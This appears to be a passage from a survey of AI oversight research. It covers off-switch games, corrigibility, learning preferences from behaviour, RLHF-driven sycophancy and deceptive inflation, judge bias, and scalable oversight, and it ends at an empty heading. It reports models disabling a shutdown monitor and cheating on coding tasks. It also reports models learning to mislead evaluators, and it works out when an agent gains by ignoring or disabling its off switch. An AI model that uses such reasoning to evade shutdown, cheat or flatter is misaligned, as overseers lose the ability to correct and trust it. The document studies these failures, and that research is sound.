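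Companies could divide control so that no one person can remove a model's safeguards or give it far-reaching new powers. For assessments, Koivula and Tlaie recommend the "four-eyes principle", which requires two people to approve a decision. Companies could apply it to their internal models too. An outside body could record how the most capable models are used, in a log that the company's leaders can't alter. Assessors could test whether someone has trained a model to serve a particular person in secret. Employees would need a safe way to report misuse. Developers could also train systems to refuse plainly illegal orders, even from the people who control them, much as armies expect soldiers to do.

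The last idea is the most contentious, because a system that can refuse its controller has to judge when to refuse, and it may be wrong. It might, for example, block a lawful order during an emergency. The risk is smaller if the system may decline to act but never resists being switched off. Such a system could still obstruct a would-be dictator, who needs it to do things, without obstructing an overseer worried about a malfunction, who mainly needs it to stop. However, a controller who is free to retrain the system can remove the refusals, so this check depends on other people having a say over training.

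Dividing control could also slow decisions. AISI ended its runs within an hour, which would have been harder if several organisations had needed to agree. A sensible rule would let any one organisation stop a system but require several to restart it or expand its powers. However, a rival or a hostile official could use this rule to keep halting harmless work.

More overseers also means more people who can misuse or lose control of a powerful model. A government with the power to stop an AI company could use that power to punish critics or demand favours. Several overseers with different interests and separate funding should be harder to corrupt than one, but the auditors in Gujarat show that many separate firms can go wrong in the same way when they face the same incentives.

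A more basic objection is that this danger is still hypothetical, while overseers have already made mistakes through inattention and poor communication. Someone who expects AI systems to depend on large human staffs for decades can reasonably put those mistakes first. But waiting is risky because the checks would have to bind the people in control, and once those people intended to misuse their position, they would have the motive and the means to block the checks.

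## Mathematical models of an overseer who makes mistakes

If an overseer makes mistakes, an agent that is trying to help people may do better by ignoring some of the overseer's decisions. Researchers disagree about whether anyone should build an agent that can do this. Mathematical models can show what an agent has reason to do at a given error rate and which assumptions the answer depends on, but they can't show how often real overseers err.

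### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering a single action. The robot's purpose is to benefit a human, but it isn't sure whether this action will. It can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait. The human, who knows what the action is worth, then either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.

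An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An earlier attempt by Soares and colleagues in 2015 had at best made an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues wanted an agent that would prefer to leave the switch alone.

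Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. If the robot waits and the human never errs, the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7.

Waiting for such a human is never worse than acting immediately or switching off, whatever the robot believes. If *U* is the action's value to the human, waiting yields the average of max(*U*, 0), which is at least as high as both the average of *U* and 0. It is higher than both if *U* could be either positive or negative. Even a robot that is 99% sure its action is good has no reason to disable the switch, because the human would veto the action only in the 1% of cases where it is bad.

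This argument works only because the human's decision carries information about the action. If lightning, rather than the human, sometimes switched the robot off, waiting would be worth the action's expected value multiplied by the chance that no lightning struck. Waiting would then never be better for the robot than immediately choosing either to act or to switch itself off.

### Adding mistakes

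Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, the good outcome contributes 7(1 − *e*) and the bad one −6*e*, so waiting is worth 7 − 13*e*. The second column of the table repeats the calculation for a robot that is more confident in its action.

| | Less sure | Surer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the action is worth +10 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
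| Probability that it is worth −20 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Value of acting at once | 1 | 8.5 |
| Value of waiting | 7 − 13*e* | 9.5 − 10.5*e* |
| Waiting is better while *e* is below about | 0.46 | 0.095 |

The more confident robot tolerates much less error from its overseer. It would bypass an overseer who is wrong 20% of the time, while the less confident robot would still wait for that overseer.

The robot makes this calculation with its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose it puts the probability of a good outcome at 0.95 when the correct figure is 0.7, and the overseer errs 20% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 8.5 and waiting 7.4, so it acts. With the correct probability, acting is worth 1 and waiting 4.4, so the robot's overconfidence has led it to act when it should have deferred to the overseer.

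Real overseers rarely make both errors at the same rate. Let *c* and *f* again be the shares of bad actions caught and of good ones wrongly blocked. Let *G* be the expected gain from the good outcome (7 in the first case) and *L* the expected loss from the bad one (6). If acting is better than switching off, waiting beats acting when

*c*/*f* > *G*/*L*.

An overseer who catches 80% of bad actions and wrongly blocks 5% of good ones has a ratio of 16, which is enough in both cases. One who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, would have to block fewer than about 1.4% of good actions for the surer robot to do better by deferring. Anthropic's classifier has a ratio of about 200, based on the company's figures for real sessions. With these payoffs, a robot would need to be about 99.8% sure of an action to do better by going around the classifier. A coding agent could easily be that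 sure of many routine commands.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of error, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The human allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)),

where a larger β means a more error-prone human. If β is 10, the human wrongly vetoes the +10 action 27% of the time but wrongly allows the −20 action only 12% of the time. An action worth −100 would get through about once in 22,000 attempts. People aren't reliably this careful when it matters, as the pilots who shut down a healthy engine in a simulator showed.

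With this kind of human, suppose the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is then

σ²*S* − |μ|*C*,

where *S* measures how steeply the human's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and *C* is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. As σ approaches zero, the first term disappears, so a robot that is certain never gains by waiting for a human who might err. The paper's example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

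A designer could keep the robot deferential by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. But in the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from.

The game also gives the robot no way to learn what an action is worth except from the human. A robot with another way might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines the case of partial information, in which the robot may also have reason to avoid shutdown.

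### When disobedience serves the person

An agent that works with someone for a long time can learn to recognise that person's mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a human. The human values each action by a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and comfort. The robot knows the features but not the weights, and treats every order as evidence about the weights. The human sometimes orders an action that isn't the best by their own standards.

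If the robot's model is correct, acting on its best estimate of the weights provably serves the human at least as well on average as obeying every order. The two policies are the same only if the human never gives a suboptimal order. The more error-prone the human, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, although it learns more slowly because the orders are poorer evidence of the weights.

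The robot can correct these mistakes because they are random. If a passenger who nearly always chooses the quiet route asks for the motorway once, the request may well be a slip. But errors that all point the same way look like a preference. A robot that learned from the students who leaned towards "non-cancerous" when sorting blood cells couldn't tell whether they were biased or deliberately avoiding false alarms, even if it learned from more of their orders.

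The proof also requires the robot to know every feature the human cares about. Suppose a car's model includes speed and fuel but not motion sickness. A passenger who asks for a slow detour that avoids winding roads will seem to the car to be making a mistake. In simulations, a robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that obeyed blindly. A robot with irrelevant extra features tended to obey too much, but still did better than one that obeyed blindly.

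In an extreme case, the robot never carries out a particular order. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions that score −1, 0 and 1 on each of two features. Unless the weights produce an exact tie, one of the outer actions is better than the middle one, so the robot will treat an order for the middle action as a mistake. If the middle action were "stop", the robot would disobey the order even if the human repeated it.

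A wrong assumption about how often the human makes mistakes can do less damage. If a robot uses the weights that make the human's orders most probable, it will take the same actions whatever error rate it assumes, because changing that rate rescales all the weights without changing the ranking of actions. The robot that is optimal under a correct model doesn't have this protection. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that this cruder method may be safer in practice.

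They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how many of them it would have followed on its own, treating each as if it were the first. A robot with the right features should nearly always agree with a first order, so one that often disagrees goes on obeying. The test worked well in simulation. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

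### When the agent's own goal is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives the main argument against relying on an agent's uncertainty to make it deferential. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent tries to serve a human whose goal it has to infer. Carey considers what happens if a programmer has made a mistake in the agent's description of that goal.

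In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the agent's formula has a plus sign instead of the minus, so that it values the risky action at either 2 or 54. This faulty agent prefers the risky action to both the safe one and being shut down, whatever it believes about θ. If the human conveys that θ is 1, this preference becomes stronger.

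The −50 outcome occurs in 5% of cases and lowers the average payoff by 2.5, more than the human can gain from all the other cases combined. If a programmer makes the agent obey every shutdown instruction, the human can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it takes the risky one. That strategy is worth 0.9. But a faulty agent will avoid the place where the switch works if it can.

Carey tries two repairs. The first gives the agent a large reward for shutting down, but then even a correctly programmed agent switches itself off. The second gives the agent exactly the reward it would otherwise have earned, which makes it nearly indifferent to shutting down, so small advantages decide what it does. If avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward, the agent leaves the switch alone, but if it could use the switch's parts for something else, it has a reason to dismantle the switch.

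The test that Milli and colleagues proposed can also fail. Suppose an agent's model records a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the agent always performs the bad one. It will predict the human's orders perfectly during the trial period, conclude that its model is sound, and then do the wrong thing indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the agent will ignore every instruction to do so.

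These mistakes in the agent's goal or its model of actions can defeat the off switch even if the agent knows exactly how often the human errs. Carey notes that a mistaken prior (the agent's beliefs before it has seen any evidence) could do the same. The theorems in favour of deference assume that the agent reasons from correct beliefs, but people need an off switch mainly when its beliefs are wrong. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if much of the rest of the system is wrong. The agent would also need to have no reason to remove the module.

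### Accepting correction regardless

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the usual definition from Soares and colleagues, under which a system is corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Such a system doesn't first work out whether the overseer is likely to be right.

Such an agent will also accept mistaken corrections, and the two worked cases indicate how much harm this does. When the robot is 95% sure and the overseer errs 20% of the time, always waiting loses 1.1 per decision if the robot's confidence is justified, but gains 3.4 if the correct probability is 0.7. Waiting is therefore the better rule if there is more than about a 24% chance that the robot is overconfident in this way. When a bad action would do far more damage, a much smaller chance is enough.

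The case for obedience is weaker when stopping is dangerous, as it could be for a car on a motorway, or when agents have been shown to be better calibrated than their overseers. But an agent's report that it is better calibrated is poor evidence, since an overconfident agent would report the same thing. For now, I expect designers to find it harder to verify an agent's confidence than to tolerate some unnecessary stops.

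*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) offers a way to turn almost any goal into one that accepts correction. In an example, an agent must cross a room to reach a target. On the direct path it may receive a request to shut down, and a detour leads to a button that prevents such requests. The original goal values the direct path at 10 if the agent refuses any request and 6 if it accepts, and values the detour at 9. The agent will therefore take the direct path and refuse. If the designer simply forbids refusal, the agent will take the detour and press the button.

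Hudson's method first lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, so it has no reason to work to prevent them. For each action, the agent then predicts how well it would do on the original goal if it refused. Its immediate reward is that prediction, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts. With a bonus of 0.1, going directly and accepting yields 10.1, going directly and refusing yields 10, and the detour yields at most 9.1, so the agent goes directly and accepts. Later rewards don't count, so the agent gains nothing by protecting its future.

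Hudson proves that this works unless the agent's goal includes having a particular goal for its own sake. The agent also performs as well as the original until a correction arrives, provided that its actions have the same effects whichever goal it has. Corrections must come through channels that the designer has specified.

Disrupting those channels must also leave the agent at least slightly worse off. The method removes the motive to avoid correction, but the agent may still disable the switch for another reason. If it could use the switch's parts for its task, dismantling the switch would have a higher predicted value and therefore a higher reward. Carey's hardest case therefore remains a problem. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect of something else.

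Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using prompts alone. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and they were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. They disabled the monitor 73% of the time when told that they could, but only 1% of the time when told to pursue the transformed goal. With the transformed goal, they still cheated in about 92% of attempts. Accepting correction didn't stop them from cheating, so someone still had to notice it and act on it.

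The method leaves the agent dependent on whoever controls the channels. Hudson warns that those controllers could use corrections to make an agent serve private interests, and suggests regulation or oversight bodies to decide who may send corrections.

### What behaviour reveals about a person's goals

An agent could avoid some of this dependence if it could work out what people want despite their mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that it can't do this from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

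Suppose a programmer approves a command that deletes a file. The programmer may have read the prompt and wanted the file deleted, or may have wanted to keep the file and failed to read the prompt. Watching more approvals would not settle which is true. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and even then, for any reward function, some planner would turn it into exactly that behaviour.

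Three of the possible explanations are especially simple:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and chooses the worst action every time.

An agent that picks the wrong explanation of a person's behaviour may do great harm. Whatever the agent does, for at least one reward function consistent with that behaviour, its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

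Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when there are many possible ones, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself, and the three explanations above add only a few lines to that description. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner's response to it also takes only a few lines, so a sensible account of what someone wants is about as simple as its exact opposite.

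The last step is to argue that the sensible account is more complex than the three simple ones. It has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the number has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann state this step as a conjecture and support it informally. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account is short.

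People, however, often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set would let an agent infer the rest from data. They think it is promising to start by assuming that people are roughly rational with random errors, and then adjust the planner to fit systematic mistakes.

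An agent that instead asks people what they want still needs some assumption about when their answers are sincere and well considered, because an answer is also behaviour. People's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

Normative assumptions are often easy to accept. In Skitka's flight simulator, the experimenters could count errors because they assumed that students wanted to respond correctly to the gauges. Milli and colleagues assume that a person's mistakes are random and that better actions are more likely. Such assumptions can still be reasonable, but the theorem means that a designer has to choose them, and data on behaviour can't reveal every bad choice.

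Even a perfectly rational person can leave an agent unsure of their goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines actions that are best under more than one goal. Someone who takes an umbrella from a stand may want to stay dry or to return it to its owner. If taking the umbrella is the only best action under either goal, the agent learns nothing about which of the two the person has by seeing them take it.

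### An overseer who sees only part of what happened

The human in the off-switch game knows what the action is worth, but someone who rates an AI system's work often sees only a log or a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches an agent when the human sees only part of what happened. In its model, the human guesses what happened from what is visible and rates the work by its expected value under that guess. If the training method assumes that the human saw everything, it rewards work for how good it looks.

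Lang and colleagues compare the agent that results with one that does what is truly best. They define two failures:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the agent causes the human to overestimate its work more, on average, and its work looks better as a result.
- *Overjustification*: the agent causes the human to underestimate its work less, on average, but the work is actually worse.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. The second failure can waste resources, even though it leaves the human better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

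A simplified version of one of their examples shows both failures. An agent's task is to install a piece of software. Installation succeeds 90% of the time. Success is worth 10, while failure is worth −5 and prints an error message. By default, a successful installation prints nothing. The agent can turn on detailed logging, which proves that the installation succeeded but reduces the value by 2 because the human dislikes reading it. It can also skip the installation, which is worth 0 and also prints nothing. When the log is empty, the human believes with probability *r* that the software is installed.

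| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value if *r* = 0.5 | Apparent value if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with default logging | 8.5 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Installs with detailed logging | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

The best choice is to install with default logging. If the human is fairly suspicious of an empty log (*r* = 0.5), detailed logging looks best, so training produces overjustification. If the human is more trusting (*r* = 0.8), skipping the installation looks best, so training produces deceptive inflation. The formal definition of overjustification is broader than the name suggests and also covers skipping, because the human no longer underestimates successful installations and the true value has fallen.

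In this example, no value of *r* leads to the right behaviour. Skipping always looks better than installing with default logging, because it produces the same empty log without the risk of an error message. Making the human more or less trusting only changes which mistake the agent learns. To teach the agent the right behaviour, the human needs some way to check whether the software is installed.

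Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever training produces an agent that looks best but isn't, and the truly best agent doesn't look best. They assume that what happened fully determines what the human sees. The proof starts from the fact that how good an agent's work looks equals its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If one agent looks better than another but is worse, it must therefore have a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate.

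The model holds the human's beliefs fixed during training, but a real overseer who discovered that the agent had been skipping installations would stop trusting empty logs. The agent in the example would then learn to use detailed logging, which is better but still not the best choice. If the human reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, apparent and true value would agree on average, though a human who knew that much would have little need to inspect the log.

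The training method could instead account for what the human can't see. Lang and colleagues show that, in the installation example, it could recover what the human wants if it had an exact model of what the human would believe after every possible log. In another of their examples, an agent can hide error messages, and a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent hid any. The ratings then determine only an average value for the two kinds of success, so even with that model and unlimited ratings, the method can't rule out a goal that rewards hiding messages.

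Lang and colleagues tested this correction on four small cases with a simulated human. Ordinary training failed in all four, while the corrected method found the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. They knew the simulated human's beliefs exactly, but real people's beliefs differ and are hard to measure. Small mistakes about those beliefs are guaranteed to cause only small errors if the ratings contain enough information to recover the goal, but not otherwise. They also suggest combining many cheap ratings based on partial information with a few expensive ones in which the human sees everything.

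## What training experiments show when the feedback is wrong

In RLHF, people first compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers by how much it predicts people will prefer them. Training then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. The raters' mistakes enter in the first step, and the later steps can enlarge them.

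### How a small preference grows

Reward models usually assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)),

where *a* and *b* are the scores of the two answers. If people choose A 55% of the time, its score ends up about 0.2 higher than B's.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how such a gap changes a model's answers. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with 30% of the false claims that users make and corrects the rest, and raters slightly prefer agreement, choosing it over correction 55% of the time. The share of false claims the model agrees with rises to 34% when β is 1, 76% when β is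 10 and 96% when β is 20.

The result also depends on how often the model agreed with false claims to begin with. If it had agreed with only one in a thousand, a β of 10 would raise that to about seven in a thousand. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the model.

Random mistakes have a different effect from a shared bias. Suppose attentive raters prefer the correction 80% of the time, but they click the wrong button on one comparison in five. The correction then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of comparisons. The score gap shrinks from about 1.39 to 0.75 but still favours the correction, and stronger training can make up the difference. If a shared bias pushes the correction's win rate below 50%, the gap favours the wrong answer, and collecting more ratings only makes the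 reward model more likely to learn that preference.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the effect of wrong feedback by training small reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published collection of human choices between answers, with some of the choices reversed. Random reversals did surprisingly little harm. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved only after Wu reversed about 16% of the choices for one model and 33% for a larger one. With 10% reversed, the reward model's accuracy in predicting people's choices fell by 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice.

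Which comparisons were wrong mattered much more. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the clearest winner left the signal largely intact, while reversing the closest 30% nearly destroyed it. Raters probably make most of their mistakes on close comparisons, so real errors may do more damage than the same number of random ones.

Wu's experiment also treats the original choices as correct, which overstates their accuracy. When 50 people judged pairs from the same collection, they agreed with the original choices only 56% of the time. If both sets of raters were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each set would be right about two-thirds of the time.

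On some trials Wu showed these participants the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. They did not object in 91% of 200 such trials. This suggests that asking raters to explain their choices is a weak check on whether they had good reasons. It doesn't mean the participants' original choices were wrong, since rating platforms don't normally swap answers.

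### Sycophancy

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, usually by agreeing with the user or flattering them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found this in all five assistants tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer while saying they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

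Sharma and colleagues tested whether human feedback was responsible for sycophancy. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset by 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

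Some forms of sycophancy increased while Claude 2 was being trained against a reward model built partly on these data. The model was already sycophantic when this training began, so human preferences can't be the only cause. But best-of-N sampling with the same reward model reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured.

They also tested the reward model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the sycophantic answers, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts and the corrections gave no explanation. The sycophantic answer usually lost to corrections with an explanation, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Sycophancy thus arises partly because raters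 can't tell what is true, and asking them to be less easily flattered wouldn't help them tell.

Agreeing with someone who is right isn't a fault, however. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement and found that much of the preference for agreement concerned users who were right. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries.

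The collections differed most where agreeing with the user was wrong. When users made unjustified moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The choice of raters and instructions therefore seems to matter a great deal.

These results weaken the idea that people simply reward flattery, but they don't rule out human feedback as a cause of flattery in models. A model rewarded for warranted agreement could learn to agree in general, and calculations by Shapira and colleagues show that even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. In their experiments with several models and datasets, score gaps in favour of agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the human choices but did not train a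 model on them.

Researchers measured sycophancy in 14 existing models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to nearly 48%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate in all 14, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini. The rate was 34% with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% with those who seemed open to it. The users were invented, so these rates don't carry over to real conversations, but the range between models suggests that developers can largely prevent sycophancy, at least on tests of this kind.

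### More convincing but no more correct

In the experiments on sycophancy, the user has already revealed what they believe. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether RLHF also makes wrong answers harder to spot when the evaluator has no stake in them. They trained two language models of about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers, and the other to write short programs. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

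Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the question-answering model, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests. The test results matched the evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as the evaluators matched each other.

| Training feedback | Increase in approval (points) | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
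|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. In the second row, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The pattern resembles what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation in their mathematical model, though nobody had designed the feedback to teach it.

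Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The evaluators didn't try less hard after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after it, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. Between 71% and 90% of them made more errors after RLHF, depending on the task, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. Most importantly, a model trained with a reward for actual correctness did improve, and misled people far less often when it was wrong. The damage therefore seems to have come from the flawed feedback rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

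Evaluators had three minutes for texts that averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take roughly 15 minutes to read. They had ten minutes to judge a program. Someone with several hours might have caught most of the errors both before and after training. But raters who produce training data at scale rarely have that long, and a developer who spot-checks a few answers may not either.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar result. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, a large increase, but all four kinds of misleading language the study measured also became more common on its main benchmark.

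### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

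OpenAI had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believes that this and other changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, so the new reward probably also encouraged sycophancy directly.

The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But measuring whether users like a model will not reveal that training has made it too eager to please, and none of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when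 the measurements look good.

The case shows that feedback from real users can contribute to a serious failure in a system with hundreds of millions of users. It can't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. People noticed the problem within two days, but a model that had become slightly more convincing when wrong, like those in Wen's experiment, might have stayed in use for much longer.

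### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models to rate answers, since models are cheaper than people and don't get tired. But these models have biases too. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews earlier work in which AI judges favoured answers because of their position, length or emotional tone, and favoured their own answers over other models'.

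In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked each other's answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. Comparing judges on the same answer is important because a model that prefers its own work may have done better work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early measurements for failing to separate bias from quality. Detailed scoring criteria don't seem to remove the bias, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found it, especially when a judge recognised an answer as its own.

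A panel of different models should reduce self-preference. If all eight medical judges vote, each model's own vote moves its average position by only about 0.15, and every model gets a similar advantage. As with human raters, a vote can't remove a preference that all the judges share, such as one for longer answers.

AI judges also abandon their choices under pressure. Wu had fifteen models choose between two answers, then pushed them to change their minds. Among the thirteen Wu could test cleanly, the median model gave in 91% of the time. Most of the fifteen had firmly objected when Wu calmly told them they had chosen the other answer, so they could keep track of their choices even though they gave in.

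Instructions can bias a judge without anyone intending it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring criteria for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each quality, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model twice, first with these criteria and then with criteria that favoured the opposite quality. After 1,000 training steps, the first version agreed inappropriately more often than the second for all 20 qualities, by 3 percentage points on average.

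The effect is modest, and the researchers picked the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to produce it. Qualities chosen at random had effects in both directions. But the gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 and was still growing when training stopped.

### When the overseer is less capable

A weaker overseer may fail even without any of these biases. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success depends on the difference in ability, using the Elo system from chess. Each model has one score as an overseer and another as an opponent trying to defeat oversight. The overseer wins with probability

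1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

where *G* is the overseer's score and *H* the opponent's. Equal scores give 50%, and an opponent who is 400 points ahead leaves the overseer a chance of one in eleven.

These scores apply to one game at a time. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used the Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, and then estimated how much a gain in general ability improves each side's play. They also allowed oversight to proceed in stages: a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages with an 80% chance each would succeed together only 51% of the time. With the best number of stages, they estimate the following success rates for a gap of 400 points in general ability:

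| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debating models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the most successful, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%. Success generally declines in all four games as the gap widens.

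Greater ability helped the overseer more than the opponent in every game except Backdoor Code. There, stronger opponents won more often because they more often produced a working flaw, not because their flaws were harder to notice. An overseer who improves along with the models may therefore keep up in some tasks and fall behind in others.

The exact percentages deserve little weight because the models were playing roles the researchers had assigned, and the estimates assume that straight lines fitted to existing models will continue to hold. Chatbot Arena scores also come from people's votes, and people may vote partly for agreeableness.

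### When imperfect feedback is good enough

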